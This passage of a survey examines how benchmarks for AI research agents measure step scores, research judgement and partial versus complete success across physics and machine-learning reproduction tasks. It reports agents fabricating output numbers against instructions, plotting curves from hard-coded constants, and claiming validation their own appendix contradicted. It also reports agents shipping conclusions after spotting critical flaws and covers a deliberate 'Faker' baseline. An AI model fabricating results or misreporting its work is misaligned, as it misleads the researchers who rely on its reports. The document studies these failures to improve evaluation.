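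The effect of tools suggests that difficulty accounts for part of the gap between checkpoint and challenge scores. Running code raised GPT-5's score on the challenges from 5.7 to 10.6 percent, and on the checkpoints (with its own answers) from 15.3 to 20.0 percent. The checkpoint score was 2.7 times the challenge score without code and 1.9 times with it. Some of GPT-5's apparent trouble with whole problems seems to have come from calculations too long to do in text.

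The challenges also varied widely in difficulty. GPT-5 without tools succeeded in about 20 of 350 attempts, and at least 12 of those successes came from three challenges, each of which it solved in at least four of five attempts. If its chance of success had been 5.7 percent on every challenge, it would almost certainly not have solved any of them that often. Such large differences between problems make failures cluster, which helps explain why pⁿ is too pessimistic for some benchmarks.

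Scores on the challenges have risen a great deal since then. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original problems, with 35.7 percent and no agent harness. That score is probably too low. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) reports an expert audit that traced most of the apparent errors it examined in physics benchmarks to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading. Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses 40 hard problems from a revised version, CritPt v2, in its main ranking and lets the models run code.

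The public grading server grades only the challenges, so the newer results don't include checkpoint scores. They show that models have become much better at complete problems of this kind, but not whether performance still drops from one checkpoint to the next.

### Removing functions from a paper's code

*SUPER* and CritPt compare whole problems with smaller questions of a different kind. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the type of work the same and varies the amount. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four machine-learning papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. The agent gets the paper with its numerical results removed, the original code with one or more functions removed, and the commands that run the experiments. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes only if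 every result is within 5 percent of what the original code produces.

Kim and colleagues chose 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, and removed one to five at a time. The table shows the pass rates, in percent, for one and two missing functions, and the independence model's prediction for two, which is the one-function rate squared.

| Model | One removed | Two removed, predicted | Two removed, actual |
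|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

With five functions missing, most of the models passed almost nothing. These models are old, so their pass rates are out of date, but the size of the drop is still informative. All four models fell below the prediction, whereas in *SUPER* every model exceeded it. The shortfall is small, though. Kim and colleagues tested 94 pairs of functions, and GPT-4o passed 8 when the prediction was about 12. That difference could be chance.

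The design also makes the task harder for reasons other than compounding errors. When more functions are missing, more experiments depend on them, so the agent has more results to get right. The average number of results rises from about 6 with one function removed to 9 with two and nearly 12 with five, but the budget stays at 50 actions, 30 minutes and one dollar. Runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 90 cents on average, so many probably came close to the spending limit.

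The mix of papers also changes as the groups of functions get larger. Kim and colleagues drew random combinations of functions from within each paper, and a paper with many functions has far more possible combinations. One paper contributes 33 of the 85 functions (39 percent), but 528 of the 977 possible pairs (54 percent) and 86 percent of the possible groups of five. If its functions are harder to write than the others, the pass rate would fall as the groups got larger, even if having more to do did not make the agents perform worse.

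With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3 percent of the tasks with access to the paper and 34.1 percent without it. Kim and colleagues looked at the attempts and found that agents could often infer the missing function from the rest of the code. The paper became more important as they removed more functions, and with four missing, the agent failed completely without it.

In a prepared step, the finished work around the gap can reveal part of the answer. When designers remove a second function, the agent has another function to write and fewer clues to the first. This is a reason to expect whole projects to be harder than pⁿ predicts, because p falls as the agent has to supply more of the surrounding work itself.

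### Repeated attempts and repairs

A second attempt could make up for a failed step, but only if the first failure was due to chance. When Kim and colleagues gave models five attempts at each single missing function and counted the best, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3 to 48.2 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.8 to 42.2 percent.

These gains are much smaller than independent attempts would produce. If GPT-4o had an independent 35.3 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all five with probability 0.647⁵, or 11 percent, and succeed at least once on 89 percent of the functions. It actually did so on only about half. It failed repeatedly on the same functions, much as GPT-5 succeeded repeatedly on the same few physics challenges.

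Even a modest gain per step compounds, however. If an agent could always pick out its best attempt, GPT-4o's 48.2 percent success rate with five attempts would correspond to 23 percent for two functions under the independence model, compared with 12.5 percent for single attempts. But the five-attempt rate relies on the benchmark's tests to identify the correct version, and a scientist with an unfinished project has no such tests. When Kim and colleagues asked the models to choose among their own five versions, the results improved only somewhat.

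Agents were better at recovering from mistakes that caused an obvious failure. The first version of their code crashed 69.4 percent of the time. In 29.1 percent of runs, the agent recovered and got the code to run, and 18.6 percent of runs ended with correct code. It seems that in roughly a tenth of runs, the agent fixed the crash but the program then gave wrong results.

The researchers also tested a fixed procedure that looked up relevant passages and code, wrote the function and ran it, without letting the agent go back. GPT-4o passed 8.3 percent of tasks this way and 35.3 percent when it could choose its own actions. The gap was smaller for o3-mini, which passed 27.8 and 33.3 percent. The two approaches differ in more than the chance to debug, but the results suggest that recovering from errors can matter a lot, especially for a model that often gets things wrong the first time. A step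 test that allows only one attempt doesn't measure this ability and could make an agent look worse than it is.

### Compounding at higher scores

Step scores are now much higher than in these experiments, which leaves less room for errors to multiply. The repaired version of SciCode has about four sub-problems per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.3 percent of the sub-problems, so it would be expected to solve 93 percent of whole problems if failures were independent, and it solved 92.2 percent. The lowest sub-problem score among the twelve models was 84 percent, which predicts about 50 percent on whole problems. But every model solved at least 69 percent of whole problems, so the weaker models' failures must have clustered in the same problems.

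DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 63 percent of single steps in *CompMat-Bench*. If steps succeeded independently at that rate, it would pass 16 to 25 percent of the three- and four-stage workflows, but with full guidance it passed 42 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 88 percent of single steps, which would give a workflow pass rate of 60 to 68 percent, but with full guidance it passed 92 percent.

Clustered failures can't explain that last result. If an agent has to get every step right, its completion rate can't exceed its pass rate on its weakest step, however its failures are distributed. Sol may have repaired mistakes along the way, some mistakes may not have counted against it in the grading, or the workflow stages may be easier than the single steps. The difference between 88 and 92 percent could also be due to chance.

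Compounding errors do little harm to the best models' results on short projects with full instructions, but they matter more on longer projects. At a success rate of 98.3 percent per step, independent errors would spoil more than half of fifty-step projects unless the agent caught some of them.

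## Judging whether the evidence answers the question

An agent can catch an error only if it decides that something looks wrong. Prepared steps rarely require that decision, because the benchmark's pass mark already defines an acceptable result. Critics of step benchmarks usually call this missing work "judgement", a vague word for fairly specific decisions.

### What the pass mark decides

The warbler student had to decide which station to start with, what to make of the seven extra ones and when to stop. She also had to decide how widely the finding applied, since records from 31 stations can support a claim about reed warblers but not about birds in general.

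A prepared step with a passing range of 1.5 to 2.1 makes nearly all of these decisions for the agent, which only has to produce a slope and check that it falls in the range. An agent that gets 2.4 knows it has made a mistake without noticing anything odd about the stations, and an agent that gets 1.9 can stop. Hiding the range leaves the agent only some of these decisions, because it can still infer from a request for a single number that no other evidence counts.

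The main studies of judgement give agents a research question with no success test, then have experts or grading models assess the whole investigation. This shows how often agents fall short. Because the studies don't compare the same project with and without a success test, they don't show how many agents would have succeeded if they had been given one.

### Fifty physics questions

Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, built the benchmark PhysClosureBench from 50 published physics studies, many of them about what very short or intense laser pulses do to matter. The agent gets a question, the physical setting and the parameters, but no paper and no procedure. It works offline for 30 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the task, and submits a report with its code and data. The researchers reproduced every source result beforehand, so they know the computers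 provided are powerful enough for the tasks.

Each attempt gets two grades. One is a score out of 10, with half a point for each of 20 yes-or-no criteria. These cover whether the agent set up the problem correctly, produced the required results, spotted their important features, explained the mechanism behind them and tested its conclusions. The other is a level of "research closure", which measures how fully the investigation answers the question. The most serious unmet requirement determines this level, however many points the agent earns elsewhere. Seven models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,050 attempts.

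| Closure level | What it means | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The investigation meets every essential requirement | 148 |
| 3 | The evidence supports the main conclusion, but a check or limit remains unresolved | 26 |
| 2 | The core results are there, but a main conclusion or explanation is missing or wrong | 212 |
| 1 | An essential result or comparison is missing | 250 |
| 0 | The central calculation is missing or invalid | 414 |

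Of the 148 attempts that reached level 4, 146 scored at least 8 out of 10. But a high score did not reliably mean that an attempt had answered the question. Of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8, 83 (36 percent) did not fully resolve it. This is partly because an agent can miss four criteria and still score 8, and any of those four may be essential.

Those 83 attempts met nearly all the criteria for setting up the problem and producing results, but missed 16 percent of those for spotting important features and 21 percent of those for explaining the mechanism. Level 4 attempts with similar scores missed only 2 and 3 percent. In one of the 83, the agent calculated the requested spectra and separated the contributions to the signal, but never connected them to the physics that produced them. Fifty-five of the 83 stopped at level 2. These agents did the steps without answering the question,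 as the critics would predict.

The rest of the benchmark supports the critics' case less. Of the 902 attempts that fell short of level 4, 664 (74 percent) were at levels 0 and 1, where the agent lacked a valid central calculation or an essential result. Bad judgement may have caused some of these failures, such as when an agent spent its time on the wrong calculation. But prepared steps that covered the same calculations would probably have exposed many of them too.

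The table shows each model's average score and how often it reached level 4, in percent.

| Model | Average score | All attempts | Tasks, at least once | Tasks, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.29 | 32.7 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83 | 22.7 | 40 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.17 | 19.3 | 40 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.50 | 10.7 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.46 | 7.3 | 14 | 2 |
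| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.28 | 5.3 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.85 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |

Opus 5 succeeded in all three runs on 18 percent of the tasks. If it had an independent 32.7 percent chance on every attempt, that figure would be only 3 or 4 percent, so its successes cluster on certain tasks. Still, on 16 of the 50 tasks it succeeded in some runs and not in others. A scientist who ran it only once would have no pass mark showing whether that run had succeeded.

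### Three endings to one investigation

One of the 50 tasks concerns the attoclock, an experiment in which a laser pulse with a rotating electric field pulls an electron out of an atom. The direction in which the electron flies off works like the hand of a clock, and it differs by a small angle from the direction the laser alone would produce. Physicists often discuss this angle as a measure of timing, but the atom's pull also bends the electron's path as it leaves.

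The agent has to determine whether this bending can account for how the angle changes with the laser's intensity. It also has to find out whether the explanation still works when the atom's pull fades faster with distance, which physicists call screening. At distance r from the nucleus, the electron's potential energy is −1/r without screening and

−(Z/r)e^(−r/λ)

with it, where λ is the screening length. For each λ, the agent must choose Z so that the atom holds the electron equally tightly. Otherwise a difference in the angle could come from the binding energy instead of the screening.

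Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all calculated the angles, but their investigations reached different levels. Gemini reported that the angle falls steadily with intensity for every potential it tested, but its saved curves rise for the shortest screening lengths, and rise and then fall for longer ones. It scored 4.5 and reached level 2. A test that graded only the curves would have missed this error, because the error is in Gemini's description of them.

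GPT-5.6 Sol described the trends correctly and explained them. At higher intensity the electron emerges closer to the atom, where the pull is stronger, but it also has more momentum, which makes it harder to deflect. The agent went wrong on the limits of the approximation, which assumes that the electron tunnels through an energy barrier. Above a field strength of 0.0625 (for the unscreened atom), the laser pulls that barrier down. The agent's diagnostic flagged a field of 0.08 as too strong, yet its report described the strong-field range as more favourable to the approximation. It scored 9.5 and reached level 3.

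Kimi K3 calculated the angle in two ways and got opposite signs. It traced the conflict to an inconsistent definition of the angle, and after the correction the two results differed by less than a millionth of a radian. It also restricted its physical claims to fields weak enough for tunnelling. It scored 10 and reached level 4.

Even this success involved a debatable decision. Only two of the intensities Kimi K3 calculated fall inside the range it gave for the unscreened atom. The grader was satisfied because both show a clear effect of screening, but two points are weak evidence for how an angle changes with intensity, and a stricter physicist might have asked for more.

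The instructions also gave the agents some help with judgement by requiring a range of intensities consistent with the model's assumptions and a statement of what the evidence does and does not establish. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore missed a limit that the task had more or less pointed out.

Across all tasks, agents met 87 percent of the applicable criteria for justifying when their conclusions hold, but only 48 percent of those for addressing a specific risk in their own method or results. Agents evidently find it easier to write about limitations than to work out which limitation matters. Of the 26 attempts at level 3, 25 had met some other criterion for validation or scope, so the agents had usually done some of this work, but not the part their conclusion depended on.

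### How far to trust the grades

GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the attempts, including its own. Mao and colleagues had five experts with physics training review 200 selected decisions about individual criteria. The experts reached a verdict on 192 and agreed with the automated grade on 81.8 percent of those. For criteria linked to closure, they agreed on 60 of 79, or 75.9 percent. They didn't check the closure levels, which each depend on several such decisions.

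Because the disagreement rate was about one in four on the decisions that matter most, the true number of high-scoring but incomplete attempts could differ noticeably from 83. That rate may not apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers reviewed consequential decisions rather than a random sample.

The grading rules could bias the results in either direction. A grader who places an attempt at level 3 for a gap in validation must name a specific way the conclusion could be wrong and describe evidence that would settle it, which protects agents from vague demands for more checks. But the rules also require extra checks of any attempt provisionally at level 4 or with a score of at least 9, so undeserved successes get more scrutiny than undeserved failures.

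A model may also grade its own work more leniently. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade its own attempts at their physics benchmark, it passed 44 of them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 37. Any similar bias in PhysClosureBench would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second.

### Correct numbers in papers that fail

FrontierPhysics, the benchmark by You and colleagues, leaves even more to the agent. 42 physicists based its 56 tasks on their own projects, which took about 270 days each on average. The instructions resemble what a supervisor might tell a student at the start of a project. The agent has to search the literature, choose its methods, and submit numerical results and a manuscript. Scripts check the numbers, and a grading model applies criteria written by the task's author. Some of these are "blockers", which the author considers essential to the work's validity.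 An attempt passes only if all the numbers are right and it meets every blocker.

No configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Because the scripts and the blockers are separate, the results also show how often an agent got every number right but still failed. The table gives the figures for seven of the models.

| Model | All numbers right, of 168 | Also met every blocker |
|---|---|---|
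| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 12 |

If the benchmark had graded only the numbers, Opus 5.5 would have scored 46 percent instead of 27, and Gemini 4 Argon's score would have been almost four times as high. Gemini 4 Argon would also have ranked above GPT-6.1 Terra, which passed more attempts overall. That reversal could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that simpler tests always rank agents correctly.

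The table also shows that models are improving quickly. Opus 5 led PhysClosureBench in October but passed only 16 attempts here, while its successor passed 46. The newest models would therefore probably have higher closure rates than Opus 5.

Failing a blocker doesn't always mean poor judgement. In a task about glassy materials, GPT-6 Astra got all the numbers right but didn't follow an instruction to include a comparison. In a task about quantum cryptography, its calculations were correct, but its papers didn't discuss what the results meant for security, which comes closer to misjudging what the question called for.

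The task authors and a team of physicists read all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, 143 of which had originally failed, to find out why agents fail. They could give an attempt more than one label. They attributed 48 percent of the failures to a lack of rigorous thinking, 34 percent to missing expert intuition, 27 percent to poor use of the literature and 26 percent to not following instructions. A count of the published labels gives about 23 failed attempts with mistakes in the physics and about six with execution errors.

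In one striking failure of rigour, the agent's program for measuring a faint, regular spacing in the distribution of galaxies reported a precise spacing even when the data contained no such pattern. In another, from a task about how polymers scatter radiation, the agent kept an incorrect sign rule while it adjusted other parameters. It then claimed to have validated its model, although its own appendix listed the problem as unresolved. Kimi K3 had a similar sign problem in the attoclock task and fixed it.

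The labels probably make execution look less important than it is. "Lack of rigour" includes programs that work in ordinary cases but fail on unusual inputs, which many programmers would call bugs. The readers used "missing intuition" when an agent seemed to know the physics but overlooked something an expert would consider important, and the person deciding what was important had often spent months on the same project.

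These labels also cover only one model, and nine of the 168 attempts had failed because of faults in the tasks or the grading. To check their criteria, You and colleagues had the grading model assess reference papers and reports that the task writers had supplied for 33 tasks. These scored 96 percent on average. This offers limited reassurance because the task writers had written the criteria with their own projects in mind, and in three tasks their material still failed a blocker.

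### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then had researchers who wrote those papers review the results like conference submissions. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model for tabular data less accurate. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments.

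The agents managed the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The expert reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

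The reviewers mostly faulted the agents' choices. Both agents tested their ideas on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked examples. The agent studying personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent building the alarm rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

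The agents could submit drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the experts' objections, including the hand-picked data, and did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments. The reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also cited a more lenient outside reviewing tool in their final reports. In the fly study, by contrast, agents often failed to see what was wrong with their own results.

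The agents would probably have scored highly at running experiments and fixing machines on a benchmark made from the prepared steps of these two projects. Nobody built such a benchmark, so this is only an inference, but it is the clearest case of the gap the critics describe.

The study is also very small. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days, so we don't know how well an expert would have done in that time. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the overstated negative result.

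A second run of the alarm project, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, also produced weak experiments and no new contribution. But this agent found a real dataset and spent its entire model budget in just over two days. Agents therefore don't always underspend, though both of these managed their budgets badly.

### One ability or several

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace most of these problems to a single missing ability. They ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks, and a grading agent sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Engineering problems made up only 7.9 percent of the failure labels. In 82.5 percent of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway.

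In one of these runs, an agent forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems found that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4 percent. The neural network had learned almost nothing, so beating it meant little. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent. Fei and colleagues argue that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", in which a researcher checks the work, acts on the results and questions the method.

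That definition contains three abilities, and lacking any one of them would explain almost any failure. The figures are also less reliable than they look. Only seven of the 45 patterns concern engineering, so its small share partly reflects how finely the researchers divided everything else. The 82.5 percent comes from a group of patterns that Fei and colleagues themselves treat as less certain. They attribute the fault to the models because it recurs in all eight combinations, but no model ran in more than one harness. The set-up also didn't force any of the agents to act on their reviews.

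Other results suggest that an agent can have one of these abilities without another. GPT-5.6 Sol read its attoclock curves correctly but mishandled the limits of its model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro misread the curves. One of the collider agents recognised a fault in its simulation but still submitted the faulty counts. Researchers on the two machine-learning case studies disagree about whether their agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had simply fixated on their early ideas.

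Whether a failure looks like poor judgement or poor execution also depends on the task. PhysClosureBench requires particular calculations, so an agent that can't do them fails for lack of results. In a more open-ended task, the same agent can substitute an easier calculation, and a reviewer may then blame it for choosing poor evidence. This may partly explain why missing or invalid results dominate the failures in PhysClosureBench, while engineering looks almost irrelevant in the study by Fei and colleagues.

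For now, "judgement" mostly means whatever work remains after execution. The critics' argument can still hold, because it requires only that this work be hard for agents and absent from the prepared steps. But to fix the problem, a developer has to know which decision is going wrong. As Fei and colleagues point out, a harness could block a report until the agent has corrected or withdrawn any claim it rejected in its own review. That might have stopped the agent with the broken neural network. It wouldn't help an agent that never considers a second explanation, because its review would contain no objection to enforce.

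## Partial credit and complete success

An agent that receives only a paper and a goal has to do the reading, planning and checking itself. Most benchmark designers still grade the finished project by splitting it into criteria and averaging the marks. Readers can misread this average just as they misread step scores, because an agent can earn most of the marks without reproducing the paper.

### Averaging the marks

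Suppose an ecologist writes ten criteria for the warbler project. The agent has to submit code, get it to run, use the public capture records, compute the March and April temperatures, apply the 5 percent rule, drop the stations with fewer than fifteen years of records, fit a model with a separate baseline for each station, report a standard error, draw the figure, and get a slope between 1.5 and 2.1 days per degree. An agent that overlooks the footnote about short records gets a slope of 2.4. It fails two criteria and scores 80 percent, even though the main number it had to reproduce is wrong.

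In general, let sᵢ be the mark on criterion i, between 0 and 1, and let wᵢ be the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. The score on one task is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ

The partial-credit score is the average of R over all the tasks. The full-completion rate is

F = (number of tasks on which every sᵢ is 1) / (number of tasks)

With equal weights, the warbler agent has R = 0.8 and adds nothing to F. If the ecologist gives the slope half the total weight and divides the rest equally, the same work scores 0.44.

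The partial-credit score is a poor guide to the full-completion rate, because missed criteria, like failed steps, can be spread across many projects or concentrated in a few. It is still better evidence than a score on prepared steps, because the agent was not given a plan or correct intermediate results.

### Four dimensions of a physics reproduction

PRBench, which Qiu and colleagues published in March 2026, consists of 30 physics papers whose main results come from numerical computation. Physicists at Peking University chose the papers and reproduced their results first. The agent gets the full paper and instructions that state the required outputs, file formats and input parameters. It has to write the code from scratch and produce the numbers behind the paper's figures. A grading agent then compares the tested agent's work with the physicists' code and data.

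Six agents attempted each paper three times. The best was GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness. The table shows its average marks, in percent, and how they add up to its overall score.

| Dimension | What earns marks | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Identifying the right formulas and algorithms | 0.05 | 78 | 3.9 |
| Code | Implementing the paper's procedure faithfully | 0.30 | 43 | 12.9 |
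| Data | Matching the reference numbers | 0.60 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Following instructions | Producing all the required files | 0.05 | 92 | 4.6 |
| Overall | | | | 34.0 |

With equal weights, the same work would score 58.5 percent. The designers' weights are easy to defend, since a reproduction is meant to get the numbers right. Even so, the agent earned a quarter of its 34 points for describing the method and delivering the files.

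The weights have much less effect on the ranking. All six agents keep their order when the weights are equal, although the gap between the bottom two grows from 0.1 to 5.3 points.

Qiu and colleagues count a run as a complete success only if it scores above 90 percent on every dimension. No agent managed this on any paper, and that result doesn't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. The models are from early 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

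The most common failure was to describe an equation correctly and then make a mistake in the code. In one task, a missing factor of i (the square root of −1) turned an entire set of results into "not a number". In a task about atomic nuclei, the agent replaced the paper's full set of equations with a simpler one. Its binding energies and radii were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against a tolerance of half a million. Mistakes like these often produced no error message, and the agents rarely worked backwards from a strange result to its cause.

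### High averages and few finished projects

Other benchmarks report both kinds of score for quite different tasks. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents questions from published machine-learning studies, an outline of each method, and the original code with the relevant scripts removed. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes two sets of 40 research projects, mostly on language processing, in which the agent has to run the experiments and write a report. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer result on the harder set.

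*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, optics and chemistry, and most of its tasks require specialist simulation software. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 requests that researchers had made to agents during their own projects. The agent under test takes over at the point where the researcher made the request, with a summary of earlier decisions and all the half-finished files.

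The table gives results for a leading agent in each study, in percent.

| Benchmark | Agent | Date | Partial credit | Complete | Rule for complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench | o3-mini in OpenHands | May 2025 | 15–21, by aspect | 0.5 | Design, code and conclusion correct, and the code runs |
| AstaBench, harder set | Claude Sonnet 4 in Asta Panda | October 2025 | 68.2 | 3 | Every criterion |
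| PRBench | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | March 2026 | 34.0 | 0 | Above 90 on each dimension |
| AstaBench, harder set | DeepSeek V4 Pro in Qiushi Engine | September 2026 | 81.6 | 10 | Every criterion |
| PaperBenchX | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | October 2026 | 59.1 | 14.0 | Weighted score above 90 |
| ARE-bench | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | November 2026 | 92.7 | 66.2 | Every criterion |

Only the two AstaBench rows use the same tasks. The ARE-bench requests are much smaller than the others, with two or three deliverables each, so they are closer to steps than to whole projects. The 66.2 percent on ARE-bench can't be compared with the 14.0 percent on PaperBenchX.

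Bragg and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to compounding errors. Li and colleagues' result roughly fits the independence model. Under that model, an agent that meets 82 percent of criteria, with about 13 criteria per project, would complete around 8 percent of projects. Li and colleagues' agent completed 4 of 40, or 10 percent.

Wu and colleagues sort the marking criteria in *PaperBenchX* into modelling (setting up the right physical system), execution (running the simulation properly) and validation (analysing the output and supporting the paper's claim). The ten agents scored lowest on validation, averaging 43 percent, compared with 63 percent on modelling and 62 percent on execution. In 304 of the 930 attempts, the agent scored at least 80 percent on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those attempts passed the 90 percent mark overall. All 304 would have scored highly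 on a benchmark that tested only modelling and execution.

In one task, the agent had to reproduce the design of a smartphone with eight antennas. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3. Both ran working simulations and got several secondary results right, such as how well some of the antennas are isolated from one another. Neither reproduced the central result, which is how little power the antennas reflect at the intended frequencies. The scores fairly reflect partial progress, but a reader would learn little from either attempt about whether the design works as published.

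Successes in PaperBenchX are also spread unevenly across tasks. All 80 successful attempts were on 22 of the tasks, and no agent completed any of the other 71. GPT-6 Astra's chance of success on a new paper therefore probably depends heavily on the paper, and its 14 percent completion rate is not a reliable estimate of its chance on any particular one.

Kon and colleagues found that the average score fell sharply as they added requirements. It was 20.6 percent when they checked only for forbidden behaviour, such as opening the original paper or making up data. It fell to 3.7 percent when they also required a correct design and conclusion, to 0.4 percent when they added a correct implementation, and to 0.2 percent when the code also had to run. The models they tested were released in 2025 or earlier and had 40 minutes per task. The 0.5 percent in the table is two of 420 attempts, too few successes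 to estimate the rate precisely.

### Marks for invented results

Partial credit can also reward an agent that hasn't done the work. Qiu and colleagues found several PRBench runs in which an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow code, and then, against the instructions, filled the output files with numbers it had computed from a simplified formula or typed in directly.

One of those tasks required a method for simulating chains of quantum particles, in which the program repeatedly sweeps back and forth along the chain to refine its answer. The agent's sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. Its plotting scripts did not use the simulation and instead drew smooth decay curves from constants in the code. Agents on this task often scored well for methodology and for delivering the required files, even when their numbers were far from correct. Those two dimensions make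 up 10 percent of the total score in PRBench, but they would make up 50 percent if all dimensions had equal weight.

Bragg and colleagues tested their scoring with a baseline agent, Faker, which prompts GPT-4.1 to make up the report, code and results of a successful project without running anything. Faker scored 39.2 percent on the easier set of projects and 25.4 percent on the harder one, at about three cents per task. GPT-5 and o3, which attempted the research in a simple harness, scored 30.0 and 34.9 percent on the easier set. The margins of error are too wide to say that Faker did better, but the average scores don't show that it did no research.

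A score on AstaBench's easier set should therefore be compared with a floor of about 39 percent instead of zero. The best agent scored 70.5 percent, well above that floor, so the scoring does detect real work. The full-completion rate doesn't solve the problem by itself. According to Li and colleagues, only two of the original agents completed any of the harder projects, so an honest attempt and a fabricated one usually both scored zero.

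Kon and colleagues found that agents in OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, and these answers raised their marks for design and implementation. An agent can also guess the right conclusion, and mock code can run without errors. The researchers therefore combined some of the criteria, so a conclusion earns marks only if the design behind it is sound. The combined scores were more stable than the separate ones.

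In PaperBenchX, the evaluators delete the agent's output files, rerun its code without internet access, and count only the regenerated files. Because a program could print the same invented numbers again, they also require the raw simulation output behind each reported value. This is the strongest protection in any of these benchmarks, but it requires the designers to have the original software and enough computing time to repeat every attempt.

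### The case for partial credit

A good argument for partial credit is that an all-or-nothing score treats an agent that misses one minor requirement the same as an agent that submits nothing. In ARE-bench, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 76 of 225 runs, but in 47 of those it missed only one or two of roughly 16 criteria. If the rule allowed two misses, the model's completion rate would rise from 66 to 87 percent.

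Li and colleagues' result is just as sensitive to the threshold for success. Their agent met every criterion on four projects and missed exactly one on at least eight others. Requiring only 90 percent of the criteria would therefore triple its completion rate, from 10 to 30 percent. Wu and colleagues chose a 90 percent rule for PaperBenchX, but there is no scientific reason to prefer that threshold to another.

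Some missed requirements are minor, and some aren't the agent's fault. In three of the projects that Li and colleagues tested, the agent lost marks because it couldn't get a language model that the task required. The most common gap, found in 16 of the 40 projects, was a lack of repeated runs or statistical tests. A scientist could ask the agent to add those, but until someone does, nobody knows whether the reported effect is more than chance, so the project may not have a result at all.

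Lin and colleagues give a clearer example of a small difference in score that matters a great deal. Two agents had to repair a program that trains a model to match camera images with three-dimensional scans. Both got the training to run again, but one met all 20 criteria and the other met 16, or 80 percent. The second agent had changed how the program aligns the coordinates, labels the overlaps and calculates the error, so it was no longer training the method in the paper. Across the benchmark, 86 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's failed runs contained at least one error of correctness, as opposed to a missing file or a broken constraint. Missing only one or two criteria is therefore often a serious failure.

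The stronger objection to all-or-nothing scores is that they don't show progress until an agent completes a task. All six agents in PRBench had a completion rate of zero, although their partial-credit scores ranged from 18 to 34 percent. In PaperBenchX, four agents each completed seven tasks, but their partial-credit scores ranged from 41 to 53 percent. A developer would need the partial scores to tell which of those four was improving.

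Partial credit can also hide large differences. The table shows results, in percent, for all seven models in ARE-bench. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average partial score in failed runs.

| Model | Partial credit | Complete | Partial credit in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.7 | 66.2 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2 | 56.9 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.3 | 39.6 | 82 |
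| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.5 | 37.8 | 77 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.7 | 30.7 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.3 | 28.0 | 80 |
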